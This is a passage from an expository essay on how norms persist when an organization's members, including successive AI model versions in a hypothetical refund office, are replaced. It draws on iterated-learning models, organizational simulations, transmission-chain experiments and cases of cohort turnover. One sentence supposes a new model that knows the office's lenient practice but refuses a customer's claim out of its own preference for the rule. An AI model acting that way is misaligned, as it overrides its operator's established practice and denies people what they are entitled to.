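- After a payment, the probability that the norm is lenient is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 0.692.
- After a refusal, it is (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8), or 0.027.

Griffiths and Kalish first assume that learners sample, adopting each norm with the probability they assign to it. People often choose in roughly this way. Lenient founders leave a payment on record nine times out of ten, so their norm survives the first succession with probability 0.9 × 0.692 + 0.1 × 0.027, or about 0.63.

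After two successions, the probability that the office is lenient is about 0.43. Leniency can survive both successions, with probability 0.626 × 0.626 ≈ 0.392. Alternatively, the first successors can turn strict, with probability 0.374, and the next ones can return to leniency, with probability 0.094, because a strict office occasionally pays by mistake. This second case adds 0.035. In general, the probability that the office is lenient after n successions is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.532ⁿ, which tends to the prior, 0.2, as n grows.

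It stops there because about as many offices then turn strict as turn lenient. If 200 of a thousand such offices are lenient, about 75 of them turn strict at the next succession, and about 75 of the 800 strict offices turn lenient. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the same thing happens with any number of possible rules, provided that learners can move from any rule to any other. The prior influences every new generation, while the founders' behaviour is a single piece of evidence that grows more distant with each succession.

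The exception is when people follow the norm without error and the two norms never lead to the same decision. One case is then enough to identify the norm, so leniency lasts forever.

Changing the assumptions gives different results for the same founders and the same prior:

| Successions | One case, learners sample | Five cases, learners sample | One case, learners pick the likelier norm | All generations read one case from the founders |
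|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

A longer record slows the decline but doesn't change the eventual result. If each generation sees ten of its predecessor's decisions, leniency survives a succession with probability 0.998, and even after a hundred successions the office is lenient with probability 0.83. No provider will release a hundred model versions soon, so in practice a good record can matter much more than the eventual result. But the record only helps if its cases distinguish the two norms. The office would pay a claim made on day 12 under either norm, so paying it doesn't show which norm the office follows. If a new generation sees only one case, and there is a 50% chance that it is of this kind, the chance of leniency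 surviving the first succession drops from 0.63 to 0.41.

Learners who pick the likelier norm, rather than sampling, follow whatever they see in this example, because one payment makes leniency likelier than strictness and one refusal does the opposite. Only the predecessor's occasional errors can then change the norm, and since they are equally common in both directions, the office eventually spends half its time lenient. The prior has no effect unless it is extreme. If the prior for leniency were below 0.1, a single payment could not outweigh it, and the office would turn strict at the first succession and stay strict. For such learners, a small difference between the priors of two model versions can have a large effect if the threshold lies between them, and has none otherwise.

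The last column applies if an AI office keeps the founders' record and shows it to every new version. The prior then affects each version's reading only once, and its effect does not accumulate down the chain, so leniency is no more likely to disappear at the tenth swap than at the first. With ten of the founders' cases on file instead of one, each new version is lenient with probability 0.998. But any error in the file is permanent. If the only case on file were one of the founders' rare refusals, every later generation would be lenient with probability 0.027, whereas in a chain leniency would sometimes come back.

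A real case log falls between these two arrangements because it keeps growing. After several swaps, most of its entries come from later versions, some of which may have become strict. A new version that reads the whole log without regard to date would treat those versions' refusals as evidence of what the founders did. To get the benefit of rereading the original record, the operator has to mark the founders' cases and point new agents to them.

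Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners share one prior, but a new model version breaks this assumption. They interpret a prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a rule, whatever the source of that reluctance. A new version is trained differently, so it may need more or less evidence than the last one. The chain then has no fixed prior to settle at, and the office's norm may change with each new version's inclinations. If the version after the founders has a prior of only 0.02 for leniency, a single case preserves the norm with probability 0.14, compared with 0.63 before. Ten cases still preserve it with probability 0.99. A long record of relevant decisions can therefore outweigh a very unfavourable prior, as long as the new version treats old decisions as evidence of how it should act.

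### Newcomers and an organizational code

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) models an organization with its own memory, which he calls the organizational code. The code consists of the beliefs that an organization keeps in its rules, procedures and norms and teaches to its members. His simulated world has 30 features, each either +1 or −1. For each feature, the code and each of the 50 members have either a belief about its value or no belief. At the start, the code contains no beliefs and the members' beliefs are random.

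In every period, wherever a member disagrees with the code, the member adopts the code's view with a fixed probability, the socialization rate. Meanwhile, the code shifts towards the majority view among the members who are right about more features than it is. Nobody observes the world directly. As Kavanagh (2011) explains in *The Lost Experiment in Exploration and Exploitation*, the best-informed members can be identified by their overall scores, but nobody can tell which of their beliefs are true. The code therefore adopts some of their errors too.

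Members and code gradually come to agree, and learning stops. The code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it, so it ends up more accurate if members are slow to accept it. Turnover also creates disagreement. March had a share of members leave each period and replaced them with people holding random beliefs. Moderate turnover improved the code if members accepted it quickly, but turnover made the code worse if they accepted it slowly. Recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, so the gains came entirely from their diversity.

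The benefit of turnover was larger in a changing world. March gave each feature a 2% chance of flipping each period. Without turnover, the code became moderately accurate and then fell to the level of guesswork, because everyone agreed with it and nobody could correct it. With 10% turnover per period, it stayed moderately accurate. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, extended the simulation and found that, in a stable world, organizations learned most when about 1% of members left each period. In a changing world, they learned nothing if no one left or if everyone left every period. Organizations with stronger socialization could withstand more turnover.

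March and Rodan measure accuracy, not continuity. Turnover helps in their simulations because it changes the code, but an organization that wanted to keep its habits might count some of those changes as losses. An office whose code includes paying on day 41 would want to correct a mistaken belief about customs forms but keep that leniency.

Rodan's case of everyone leaving every period is also harsher than a model swap, which replaces all the members once and then leaves them in place for months. Under March's rules, a single complete replacement leaves the code intact and makes the members' beliefs random again. Suppose the code is right about 24 of the 30 features. A newcomer with random beliefs would have about a one in 40 million chance of doing better, so the code has nobody to learn from. The newcomers do learn from the code, and at a socialization rate of 0.5, about 3% of their original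 disagreements with it remain after five periods. A mature code should therefore survive the loss of every member almost unchanged.

Newcomers can change a young code more easily. If it is right about only 12 features, about one newcomer in six will have more accurate beliefs than those in the code, and these newcomers will begin to change it while the others are still learning it. Even so, the original members' departure destroys only the knowledge and habits that the code had not yet absorbed from them.

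This is more encouraging for wholesale replacement than what Simmel wrote about the clergy, but March's members influence each other only through the code and never teach one another directly, so losing contact between old and new members can't do any damage in his model. Kavanagh mentions later versions in which people also learn directly from each other. In those versions, a complete replacement would remove teachers as well as pupils.

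New AI agents also differ from March's recruits, who arrive with random, independent beliefs. Ten copies of a new model version arrive with the same beliefs, and probably with a good deal of knowledge. If their beliefs are less accurate overall than the code's, the code learns nothing from them. If their beliefs are more accurate, all ten count as experts and agree. Under March's formula, the code will then almost certainly adopt their view wherever it differs. If a single expert would change the code half the time, ten who agree would fail to change it only about once in a thousand times. The code will change even on features where it was right and the new version is wrong. Among fifty diverse recruits, those who were right would have outvoted those who were wrong on many of these features.

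Whether this threatens an AI office depends on who can change its rules. In March's terms, an operator who doesn't let agents edit the instructions has fixed the code, and agents who read those instructions at the start of every session undergo very fast socialization. That protects the office's written goals when all the models are replaced, but it has the drawback March describes: the office stops learning from its members.

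The members in March's model also have no wishes. Once they accept that the office pays longtime customers on day 41, they no longer think that it shouldn't. Griffiths and Kalish's learners likewise follow whatever norm they settle on. Only the dynastic games include people who want things, and those games assume that successors want the same things as their predecessors. None of these models therefore includes a new version that correctly concludes from the log that the office has always paid longtime customers on day 41, but refuses to pay the next one because it cares more about the 30-day rule.

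## Laboratory experiments on groups whose members are replaced

Since the 1950s, psychologists and economists have replaced the members of small groups in laboratories to see which habits newcomers keep. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) sorts experiments on cultural transmission into three designs. In a transmission chain, one participant studies some material, such as a story, and reproduces it for the next, who does the same. In the replacement method, a small group works on a task together while the experimenter replaces one member at a time. In a closed group, the members stay the same throughout.

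Of these designs, the transmission chain is the closest to an overnight model swap, because everyone is replaced at each step and only the material carries over. Most chains have one person per generation, which still fits the swap because ten copies of one model can count as a single learner. The replacement method matches the human refund office, where a new clerk joins nine existing ones. Closed groups never replace their members, so they serve only as a comparison.

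### A belief that outlived the people who planted it

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell had accomplices plant a false belief in small groups, then removed the accomplices. They used an illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move a few centimetres. *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) describes one version, in which two of the three people in a group were accomplices who had agreed to exaggerate how far the light seemed to move. All three gave their estimates publicly, accomplices first, for thirty rounds. A genuine participant then replaced one accomplice, and after thirty more rounds another replaced the second. The replacements continued for ten generations.

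According to Mesoudi and Whiten, the exaggeration lasted for about four or five generations after the last confederate had left. In a group of three, nobody in the third of those generations had met a confederate, so people were learning the exaggeration from others who had themselves learned it. Estimates then returned to the level of control groups without confederates, much as Griffiths and Kalish's learners return to their prior.

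These groups replaced one member at a time, so old and new members sat together. Simmel thought that such conditions kept the clergy the same, but here they only delayed the loss of the group's belief. Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, report Jacobs and Campbell's conclusion that any belief that persists must have some inherent value, and that social influence alone could not withstand "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction".

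However, participants could compare the exaggeration with what they saw in every round. A refund clerk has no similar way to check whether paying on day 41 is right, so the habit of leniency might last longer than the exaggeration did.

### Which norms newcomers keep

Later experimenters introduced more useful norms. Caldwell and Eve describe a study in which Weick and Gilfillan (1971) gave groups strategies for solving a task. Groups faithfully passed on an effective strategy for many generations but soon abandoned a more complicated one.

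*The transmission of norms regarding group decision rules* (1997) describes a similar test with a task closer to office work. Groups decided which fictitious job applicants to hire. Confederates started half the groups with majority voting and the other half with a rule that the longest-serving member decided alone. As newcomers replaced the original members, the groups that began with majority voting kept it, and every group that began with the seniority rule switched to majority voting. The experimenters also told half the groups that their decisions were correct and half that they were wrong, but this made no difference to whether a group kept its rule.

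The newcomers presumably arrived believing that voting was the fair way to decide. If so, that belief led them to keep one inherited rule and abandon the other. Similarly, a new model that thinks it fair to pay a longtime customer on day 41 might keep the refund office's habit with little help from the records. If it thinks the exception is unfair, it may drop the practice despite a note that the practice has worked well.

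Newcomers sometimes accept seniority. In trading experiments that Insko and colleagues ran in the early 1980s, groups of four made and exchanged paper models, and about every 20 minutes a newcomer replaced one member of each group. Mesoudi and Whiten report that groups that could trade freely earned more as the replacements went on, partly because they had developed a rule that the longest-serving member took charge. This rule couldn't pick a leader in an office that replaced all its AI agents at once, because they would all have served equally long.

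The laboratory groups were so short-lived that their habits may have been easier to change than a real workplace's. Caldwell and Millen describe a much slower experiment with chimpanzees, in which Menzel and colleagues (1972) formed 17 successive trios. Each trio lived together for at least two months before a newcomer replaced the longest-standing member, so the whole succession must have taken nearly three years. The first two trios avoided two unfamiliar objects. One chimpanzee in the third trio began playing with one of the objects, another in the fifth began playing with the other, and later trios continued to play with both after those two chimpanzees had left. The group's history was a better predictor of how a chimpanzee would treat the objects than the chimpanzee's own temperament.

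### How groups instruct newcomers

Zucker (1977) repeated the point-of-light experiment with instructions emphasizing that the participants belonged to an organization. Mesoudi and Whiten report that newcomers then adopted the exaggeration significantly more faithfully. This bears on Pettit's argument that members of a group agent must think in terms of "we". For people at least, a few words about belonging to an organization can make an inherited judgment more persuasive, even when it is false. Telling new agents "you are the refund office" might not have the same effect, because Zucker's newcomers had experienced members beside them and new agents would not.

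Baum, Richerson and colleagues, in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* (2004), recorded what experienced members told newcomers. The 278 students worked in groups of four, and each group had to agree on whether to solve an anagram on a red card or a blue one. A red anagram paid each member 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents but was followed by a time-out of one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. An anagram took about a minute to solve, so with three-minute time-outs each member could earn about $1.20 in twelve minutes if the group always chose red, but only about 75 cents if it always chose blue. Every twelve minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations.

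By the fourth generation, all six groups with three-minute time-outs strongly preferred red. The preference generally lasted after everyone who had discovered it had left, with occasional lapses. With one-minute time-outs, blue paid slightly better, but earnings varied so much that groups could hardly tell, and their choices kept fluctuating.

Experienced members began instructing newcomers almost as soon as they sat down. Most of what they said was accurate. False statements, which Baum and colleagues call mythology, were about an eighth as common as accurate ones. For example, some members said that the time-outs lasted five minutes. Bare orders such as "Just choose red" were about an eighth as common as myths. Myths made up 10% of the guidance in sessions with two- and three-minute time-outs but only 4% in those with one-minute time-outs. Baum and colleagues suggest that members may have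 exaggerated to win newcomers over faster. Some groups also chose the other colour once, apparently to show the newcomer what would happen.

The members had a strong reason to teach each newcomer, because nobody could earn anything until the newcomer agreed to a colour. Baum and colleagues expect people would teach less if each could choose their own anagrams. Refund clerks who decide claims separately are in that position, so staff in an ordinary office may pass on their habits less diligently than these groups did.

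Teaching can also preserve a mistake. In two pilot sessions with two-minute time-outs, groups came to choose only blue anagrams, although red ones paid better. The experimenter eventually made them take some red ones, but they usually failed to notice that no time-out followed, and went straight back to blue. Replacing all four members at once might have ended the mistake, provided that nobody had left the new members a note recommending blue.

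### Records without contact

In 1932 Frederic Bartlett published the first transmission chains, in which English participants read material such as Native American folk tales and recalled it for the next person. Mesoudi and Whiten report that the stories became much shorter and lost most of their detail. Participants removed supernatural events that made no sense to them or replaced them with familiar ones. In their earlier chains, Mesoudi and Whiten found that people described everyday events in increasingly abstract terms. In the refund office, "we paid a customer of twenty years on day 41" might become "we use discretion with late claims". A strict agent could accept the second statement without ever paying a late claim.

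Bartlett's participants had to work from memory, but an AI office can copy its case log exactly. The comparison therefore applies mainly to summaries, if each model version rewrites the summary it inherited and discards the original.

Some knowledge survives well without any contact between generations. In an earlier experiment by Caldwell and Millen, successive builders of paper planes improved even when they could see only their predecessors' finished planes. Having more people to learn from may not help much. When Caldwell and Millen varied the size of the overlapping groups, larger groups improved no more than smaller ones.

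Caldwell and Eve tested whether a tower design would persist when it was passed on through photographs. Each participant had three minutes to study photographs of two earlier towers made of spaghetti and modelling clay, and seven minutes to build one as tall as possible. Each chain had five builders, and the last three never saw the towers that the experimenters had built to start the chain. Half the chains began with a square design and half with a tripod. Some builders knew that their pay depended only on height. The experimenters falsely told others that their towers would first undergo structural tests, which made it hard to predict whether a new idea would earn them more.

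Builders who expected the tests copied more. In the chains that began with the square design, the last three builders' towers had 2.5 of its four distinctive features on average, compared with 1.1 when pay was predictable. In the chains that began with the tripod, the figures were 1.9 and 1.4. Earlier work had shown that the square design was worse than the tripod, but builders copied both about equally closely.

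Uncertainty had a similar effect when people could watch and talk to their predecessors. In *Conservatism in Laboratory Microsocieties*, Caldwell and Millen (2010) had staggered groups of people build towers. Towers officially measured after five minutes in front of a desk fan resembled others from the same chain more than towers measured immediately did. Their official heights also improved less over the generations.

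The benefit of leniency with late claims is hard to predict, since a grateful customer may not return for months. If new agents respond to this uncertainty as these builders did, they might copy the old decisions. But they would also copy any bad habits whose harm is equally hard to see.

### Written advice to a successor

The closest human case to an AI agent leaving notes for its replacement is an experiment reported in *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Inter-Generational Games* (Schotter and Sopher, 2000). Pairs of students played a game once and then handed over to a new pair. Each player chose option 1 or option 2 without speaking to the other. If both chose 1, the first player received $6 and the second $2. If both chose 2, the amounts were reversed, and if their choices differed, neither received anything. Players also received half of what their own successors earned,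 which gave them a reason to care how their successors did.

Before choosing, each player could see how every earlier pair had played and read private advice from their own predecessor, who recommended an option and gave a written explanation. After 52 generations, Schotter and Sopher started two additional lines of successors from the same point. In one, which ran for about 80 more generations, players received advice but saw only the previous pair's result. In the other, which ran for 66, players saw the complete history but received no advice.

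Players with both advice and history chose the same option more than half the time, compared with less than a third of the time for players with history alone. Removing most of the history but keeping the advice made little difference. Players with only the history matched less often than if they had each tossed a coin, which would produce a match half the time, perhaps because each was holding out for the option that paid them more. Mesoudi and Whiten add that advice produced long stable periods broken by brief, rapid change, while play without advice fluctuated continually.

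Schotter and Sopher still emphasized advice in the published version, *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Intergenerational Games* (2003). But each condition had only one line of successors, and one influential piece of advice could have affected many later generations. The experiment therefore gives less evidence than the same number of independent generations would.

If the result holds for AI agents, a complete case log may be a poor substitute for a short recommendation. The log shows that the office paid some late claims and refused others. A departing agent could add, "Pay longtime customers who are a few days late, because we want to keep them." The new agents would then know which decisions to follow, and why.

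Schotter and Sopher's players did better with private messages, but Anderlini and colleagues proved that such messages can also sustain very bad outcomes. In *Trust and trustworthiness in games* (2025), one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Advice from the previous generation led senders to send less, although receivers tended to return more. So advice can make newcomers warier of their partners as well as help them coordinate.

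### All at once or in stages

A direct test would replace the members of some groups all at once and those of others in stages, with the same task and norm. A brief search of the literature found no such experiment. The closest study, *Birth, death and public good provision* (Duffy and Lafky, 2015), compared groups with staggered membership to closed groups.

The participants played in groups of four. In each period, each person divided 100 tokens between a private account, which paid its owner 10 cents a token, and a public account, which paid each of the four members 4 cents a token. Each member would earn $16 if everyone put all their tokens in the public account, and $10 if no one put in any. But any individual could earn more by keeping their own tokens. In the closed groups, the same four people played for 12 periods. In the staggered groups, which played for 36 periods, a newcomer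 replaced one member every three periods.

People in closed groups usually give less as such games go on. Duffy and Lafky found that contributions fell significantly less in the staggered groups, and that members of these groups gave more in their final period than members of closed groups did. Nobody could talk, and newcomers learned nothing about earlier contributions when they arrived, so older members hadn't taught them to be generous. Duffy and Lafky point out that everyone in a closed group reaches the last period together, whereas a departing member of a staggered group leaves behind people who will keep playing together.

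This is somewhat relevant to wholesale replacement, because ten clerks who all leave on the same Friday also share a last day and might cooperate less as it approaches. AI agents would have the same problem only if they knew the replacement date and it affected their behavior. But Duffy and Lafky's closed groups had no successors, so their results can't show what successors would have kept.

How fast newcomers arrive can also matter when nobody leaves. In a similar game that Ranehill reports in a CESifo working paper, groups that grew slowly cooperated more than groups that grew fast. Slow growth benefited both existing members and newcomers, perhaps because it let people keep expecting others to cooperate. A model swap leaves the group the same size but makes every agent a newcomer.

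Ideally, the missing experiment would vary contact between old and new members separately from the timing of replacements. Some groups could replace one member every ten minutes, and others could replace all four after forty minutes. Under each schedule, half the newcomers would spend time with the people they were replacing, and half would receive only written notes. If the groups with notes lost their norm equally often under both schedules, but those with contact kept it, an operator would have more reason to overlap old and new agents than to stagger the upgrades.

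Even then, the results might not carry over to AI collectives, because human newcomers usually have a lot in common with the people they replace. Baum and colleagues' participants were all students at one university, aged 17 to 31, and most came from the psychology department's subject pool. They rarely tried to calculate which colour paid better, and the researchers thought that economics or engineering students might have behaved differently. Successive model versions could differ in similar ways, and the new agents might then recalculate the value of a habit that the old ones had copied.

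## Human organizations that lost many members at the same time

Some organizations lose many experienced employees at nearly the same time and bring in about as many new workers. Huckman and Barro (2005), in *Cohort Turnover and Productivity*, call this cohort turnover. Their examples are military units relieving each other in combat, changes of political administration, replacement workers brought in during strikes, and the junior doctors of teaching hospitals. Law and consulting firms fall somewhere between cohort turnover and gradual turnover, since most of their recruits start in late summer or early autumn but their experienced staff leave throughout the year. A later version of the paper, quoted in Roberto's *Employee Turnover* (2014), limits the term to planned departures. An overnight model swap usually fits even this narrower definition, because the operator plans when it happens.

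The effects of turnover are usually hard to measure because an organization's performance also affects who leaves, and good workers may stay longer. Studies of teaching hospitals avoid this problem because junior doctors there change over every July, however well the hospital is doing.

### July in teaching hospitals

Residents are medical school graduates who train in a hospital for three to five years, where they admit, treat and discharge patients. Around 1 July each year, the most senior residents leave, new graduates arrive as interns, and the rest move up a year. If the year groups are about equal in size, between a fifth and a third of the residents are new. An intern may start with the same duties that the previous intern had after a year of practice. The changeover takes two or three weeks. Nurses, technicians and attending physicians (the senior doctors who supervise residents)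 stay.

Huckman and Barro used patient records from roughly 700 hospitals a year between 1993 and 2001. Hospital deaths rise in winter and fall in summer, so comparing July with May could hide the effect of new doctors. They measured how length of stay and deaths changed from April–May to July–August at teaching hospitals, then subtracted the change over the same months at hospitals with few or no residents. They also adjusted for patients' age, other illnesses and similar risks.

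In major teaching hospitals, which have at least one resident for every four beds, the average stay lengthened by 0.11 days, or 1.9%, relative to the comparison hospitals. Mortality rose by 0.12 percentage points against an average of 2.82%, or about one more death per 820 patients. Both effects shrank over the rest of the year, and by January–March neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Teaching hospitals with fewer residents had slightly longer stays but no significant rise in mortality.

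Mortality did not rise significantly in the third of major teaching hospitals with the most residents per bed, where the harm ought to be greatest because residents do most of the work. The estimated increase there was 0.05 points, compared with 0.17 and 0.15 in the other two thirds, though with groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

Later research has weakened the case for any rise in mortality. *Researchers evaluate impact of July effect in teaching hospitals* (Vidinsky, 2011) reports on John Young and colleagues' review of 39 studies, which found mixed results, with some evidence of higher mortality and less efficient care. *The July Effect That Wasn't* (Mark) describes later studies. A 2013 study found that mortality among high-risk heart-attack patients in teaching-intensive hospitals was 18.8% in May and 22.7% in July. A 2023 study of 1.3 million heart-attack admissions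 found lower mortality in July than in May. Also in 2023, Zogg and colleagues reviewed 113 studies, 81% of which had found no July effect. Pooling the results, they estimated that the odds of dying were 1% higher after the changeover, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% lower to 5% higher.

Mark concludes that the July effect is a myth, but accepts that stays and procedures get longer in July. Mark also objects that Huckman and Barro tested many groups of hospitals without allowing for the chance that some would show an effect by luck. That is a good reason to be cautious about their results for particular groups, but Huckman and Barro's estimate for major teaching hospitals as a whole, a rise of about 4%, falls just inside Zogg and colleagues' interval, so a small effect in those hospitals remains possible.

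### The senior doctors who stay

Huckman and Barro suggest that close supervision may explain why some hospitals avoided the rise in mortality. In the fifth of major teaching hospitals with the most attending physicians per resident, mortality rose by only 0.004 points after the July changeover, compared with 0.15 points in the rest. The evidence is preliminary. The difference was statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and not even by that standard once they allowed for the possibility that prestigious hospitals attract residents who learn faster. The number of attending physicians per resident also measures how many senior doctors were available, not how closely they supervised residents.

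Supervision could still help. An attending physician has worked with last year's residents, knows how the hospital does things, and can correct an intern in the first week. In the refund office, a human manager who knew about the leniency could correct ten new agents in the same way, as long as the manager saw the claims they refused.

Longer stays are harder to interpret, because less skilled interns and more cautious ones could produce the same figures. Mark suggests that new interns may be slower because they are more careful. Huckman and Barro raise a similar question about an earlier study, in which interns in a neonatal intensive care unit ran up higher charges than experienced colleagues. The extra tests could have been useful thoroughness or a sign of inexperience. If interns are less skilled, the hospital has lost some competence, but if they care more about safety and less about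 cost than last year's residents did, the balance between the hospital's goals has shifted, at least for a few months.

### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

On 3 August 1981, most US air traffic controllers went on strike. Two days later, President Reagan dismissed those who had not returned to work. About 11,400 of 17,272 controllers had walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, a National Transportation Safety Board investigation conducted that August and September. This unplanned loss of staff was much closer to wholesale replacement than the July changeover.

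*Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998) reports that 4,669 operational controllers remained after the 1981 strike. *Aviation Safety* (1986), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, counts only fully qualified controllers, those certified for every position in their area. Their number fell from 13,200 before the strike to about 3,400 after it. A similar loss in a refund office with ten experienced clerks would leave two or three.

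The NTSB concluded that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, had not changed or compromised any basic procedure to keep the system going. Instead, the FAA handled less traffic, with capacity at 75% to 83% of the airlines' pre-strike schedules. After a model swap, an operator could similarly give the new agents only some of the cases at first.

The FAA had lost experienced controllers. Before the strike, a controller took four or five years to qualify fully. The government then waived its rules on minimum time in each grade, which cut the time to qualify roughly in half. But only about half of the recruits passed their training, while the FAA had planned for 65%. The FAA attributed this partly to applicants having less aviation background than before.

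The FAA had about 9,300 fully qualified controllers by September 1985. GAO's *Limited Success Rebuilding Staff and Finalizing Aging Aircraft Plan* reports 10,800 in September 1990, still about 2,400 fewer than before the strike. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) found the workforce about 4% short of its overall target, with large differences between facilities. Broach puts full recovery in mid-1992, almost eleven years after the dismissals. By then, almost 28,000 people had entered the agency's academy, according to an FAA official quoted by Jetwhine (2026).

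In the GAO's 1986 report, most controllers, supervisors and managers rated the system's safety as adequate to excellent. But the Flight Safety Foundation, which the GAO had consulted, concluded that the system was less safe than before the strike. In a 1989 GAO follow-up, *Aviation Safety*, most controllers said that trainees were not learning enough about emergencies, bad weather, holding patterns and backup systems. Trainees get few chances to practise most of these on an ordinary shift.

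This fits an inference Huckman and Barro draw from earlier research. Standardized work seems to withstand turnover well, because newcomers can learn it from written instructions. Highly innovative work may also suffer less, because it gains from new ideas. The most vulnerable tasks may therefore be those that need moderate improvisation. Handling late refund claims is probably one of them.

Some of the harm came from empty posts rather than from new staff. The FAA lost the controllers within days but took a decade to hire and train their replacements, and the controllers who remained worked a lot of overtime. A model swap leaves no posts empty, so the FAA's slow recovery is weak evidence of how long an AI collective would need to recover.

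The FAA's goal of moving aircraft safely did not change, because the agency still had managers, procedures and legal duties to carry it forward. The dismissals ended the union's campaign by removing most of its members, on whom it had depended, and the union eventually lost the right to represent controllers. Five years later, GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986) reported that the controllers then at work opposed rehiring the ones who had been fired. The comparison is imperfect because these controllers had their own reasons to oppose the strikers' return. Those who stayed had either refused to strike or gone back to work, and the newcomers had applied for the strikers' jobs.

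### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material used in some US nuclear warheads. The people who knew how to make it left over many years, but production had stopped, so no successors were working beside them. The case is therefore more useful for studying what happens when old and new members don't work together than for studying sudden departures.

In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed a material called Fogbank again. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff with expertise in producing it had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities.

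The NNSA recognized the danger. It planned to relearn the process in the pilot plant while it built a new factory, then allow two years for solving problems before full production. But it interrupted the pilot work to pay for other programmes, and the factory opened about a year late. It also put off developing a substitute material, confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In March 2007, it discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to meet the September deadline, and the first refurbished warhead was ready a year late, in September 2008. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby.

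In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints, the NNSA denied that it had ever forgotten the recipe for Fogbank, but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made its task harder. The agency had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008 and described the new material as at least as good as the original.

The agency could have had the recipe and still not known how to make Fogbank. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory that explains the failures. The original purification process had left behind an impurity that slightly altered the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that alteration. Nobody had documented this or tested for it. The new factory's purification removed more of the impurity, which made the product worse.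 Once the engineers understood the cause, they added the impurity deliberately and monitored its level.

Long contact with the original staff might not have prevented this, because they may not have known the impurity mattered. A model swap could remove a helpful flaw in the same way. Suppose the refund office's database lists two dates for longtime customers, and the old model often mistook the later one for the date of purchase. A more accurate model would read the right date and refuse the claim on day 41, under the same instructions. The owner couldn't have learned the reason by asking the old model, because it hadn't detected its mistake.

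Fogbank's purpose stayed the same. The new material had to meet the warhead's design requirements, and the Navy wanted Fogbank rather than a substitute because Fogbank had worked in nuclear tests. The engineers therefore had a standard for recognizing a bad batch, even though they did not yet know how to make a good one. The refund office has no such standard for late claims unless somebody has written down which ones it should pay and why.

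Written requirements can also preserve a goal after it is no longer needed. The GAO's 2009 report covers a second weapon, the B61 bomb, which the NNSA tested under conditions specified in the 1960s. The military no longer used the bomb in those conditions, but US Strategic Command, which was responsible for reviewing such requirements, failed to do so during a study in 2001 and 2002. It took another two years to tell the NNSA, and two more to change the requirement. Meanwhile, the NNSA worked on, and then abandoned, a new material that would meet the old specification. The old requirement could govern all this work without anyone remembering its purpose or still wanting the result.

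### Competence and goals

Death rates, staffing levels and failed batches measure how well an organization does its work, but they are poor evidence of whether its members still want the same things. A hospital's new residents could care more about research and less about comforting patients than the last group did, without any change in the death rate.

Changes of government might be more informative. Huckman and Barro cite a finding that 40% of turnover in the US Attorney's Office between 1969 and 1999 came in a president's first year. A new administration may replace people because it wants different priorities, so a study could compare the kinds of cases prosecutors brought before and after the change. It would still be hard to separate the effects of new people from those of new orders.

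All these organizations also kept more of their experienced people than would remain if every AI model were replaced overnight. Most of a teaching hospital's staff stay through July, and about a quarter of the fully qualified controllers remained after the strike. Even the NNSA, which had almost nobody left who knew how to make Fogbank, had weapons designers who knew what the material was for.

As in the laboratory groups, the newcomers also resembled the people they replaced. Interns have spent years in medical school learning what doctors are supposed to care about, and trainee controllers already accepted that aircraft should not collide. A new model version has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and may well share such broad aims. But no profession teaches the local habit of paying a longtime customer on day 41, so the owner of the refund office has little reason to expect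 either a new clerk or a new model to have it.

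## Experiments that change the model and keep the records

A researcher can change an AI agent's model while keeping every instruction, note and past case identical, whereas a human organization can't replace its staff and hold everything else still. In work from 2023 cited by Kang and colleagues, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which then powered ChatGPT, changed substantially from one version to the next. But a deployed agent also has records, and several experiments from 2026 tested whether these keep its behaviour steady when the model changes. All of them used single agents, so they don't show how copies in a collective affect one another.

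### One set of instructions under three models

In a November 2026 experiment, Kang and colleagues changed an agent's model but kept its external state and protocol fixed. They used Google's Gemma 4 31B, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The state was a short text describing an office assistant for whom rules were non-negotiable. It included three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners, such as declining a manager's request to skip a verification step. The protocol consisted of 96 workplace cases from 12 regulated fields, along with the relevant rules. In each run, the agent first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose an option in a specific case, and finally responded when someone challenged its choice. A separate model judged whether the final choice followed the rules.

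Each model ran every case five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs. In the first condition, the agent had the stored state. In the second, it had the same state in a fresh session, which showed how much behaviour varied when the model stayed the same. The third condition removed the state but kept the rules, and the fourth added a paragraph about the change of model.

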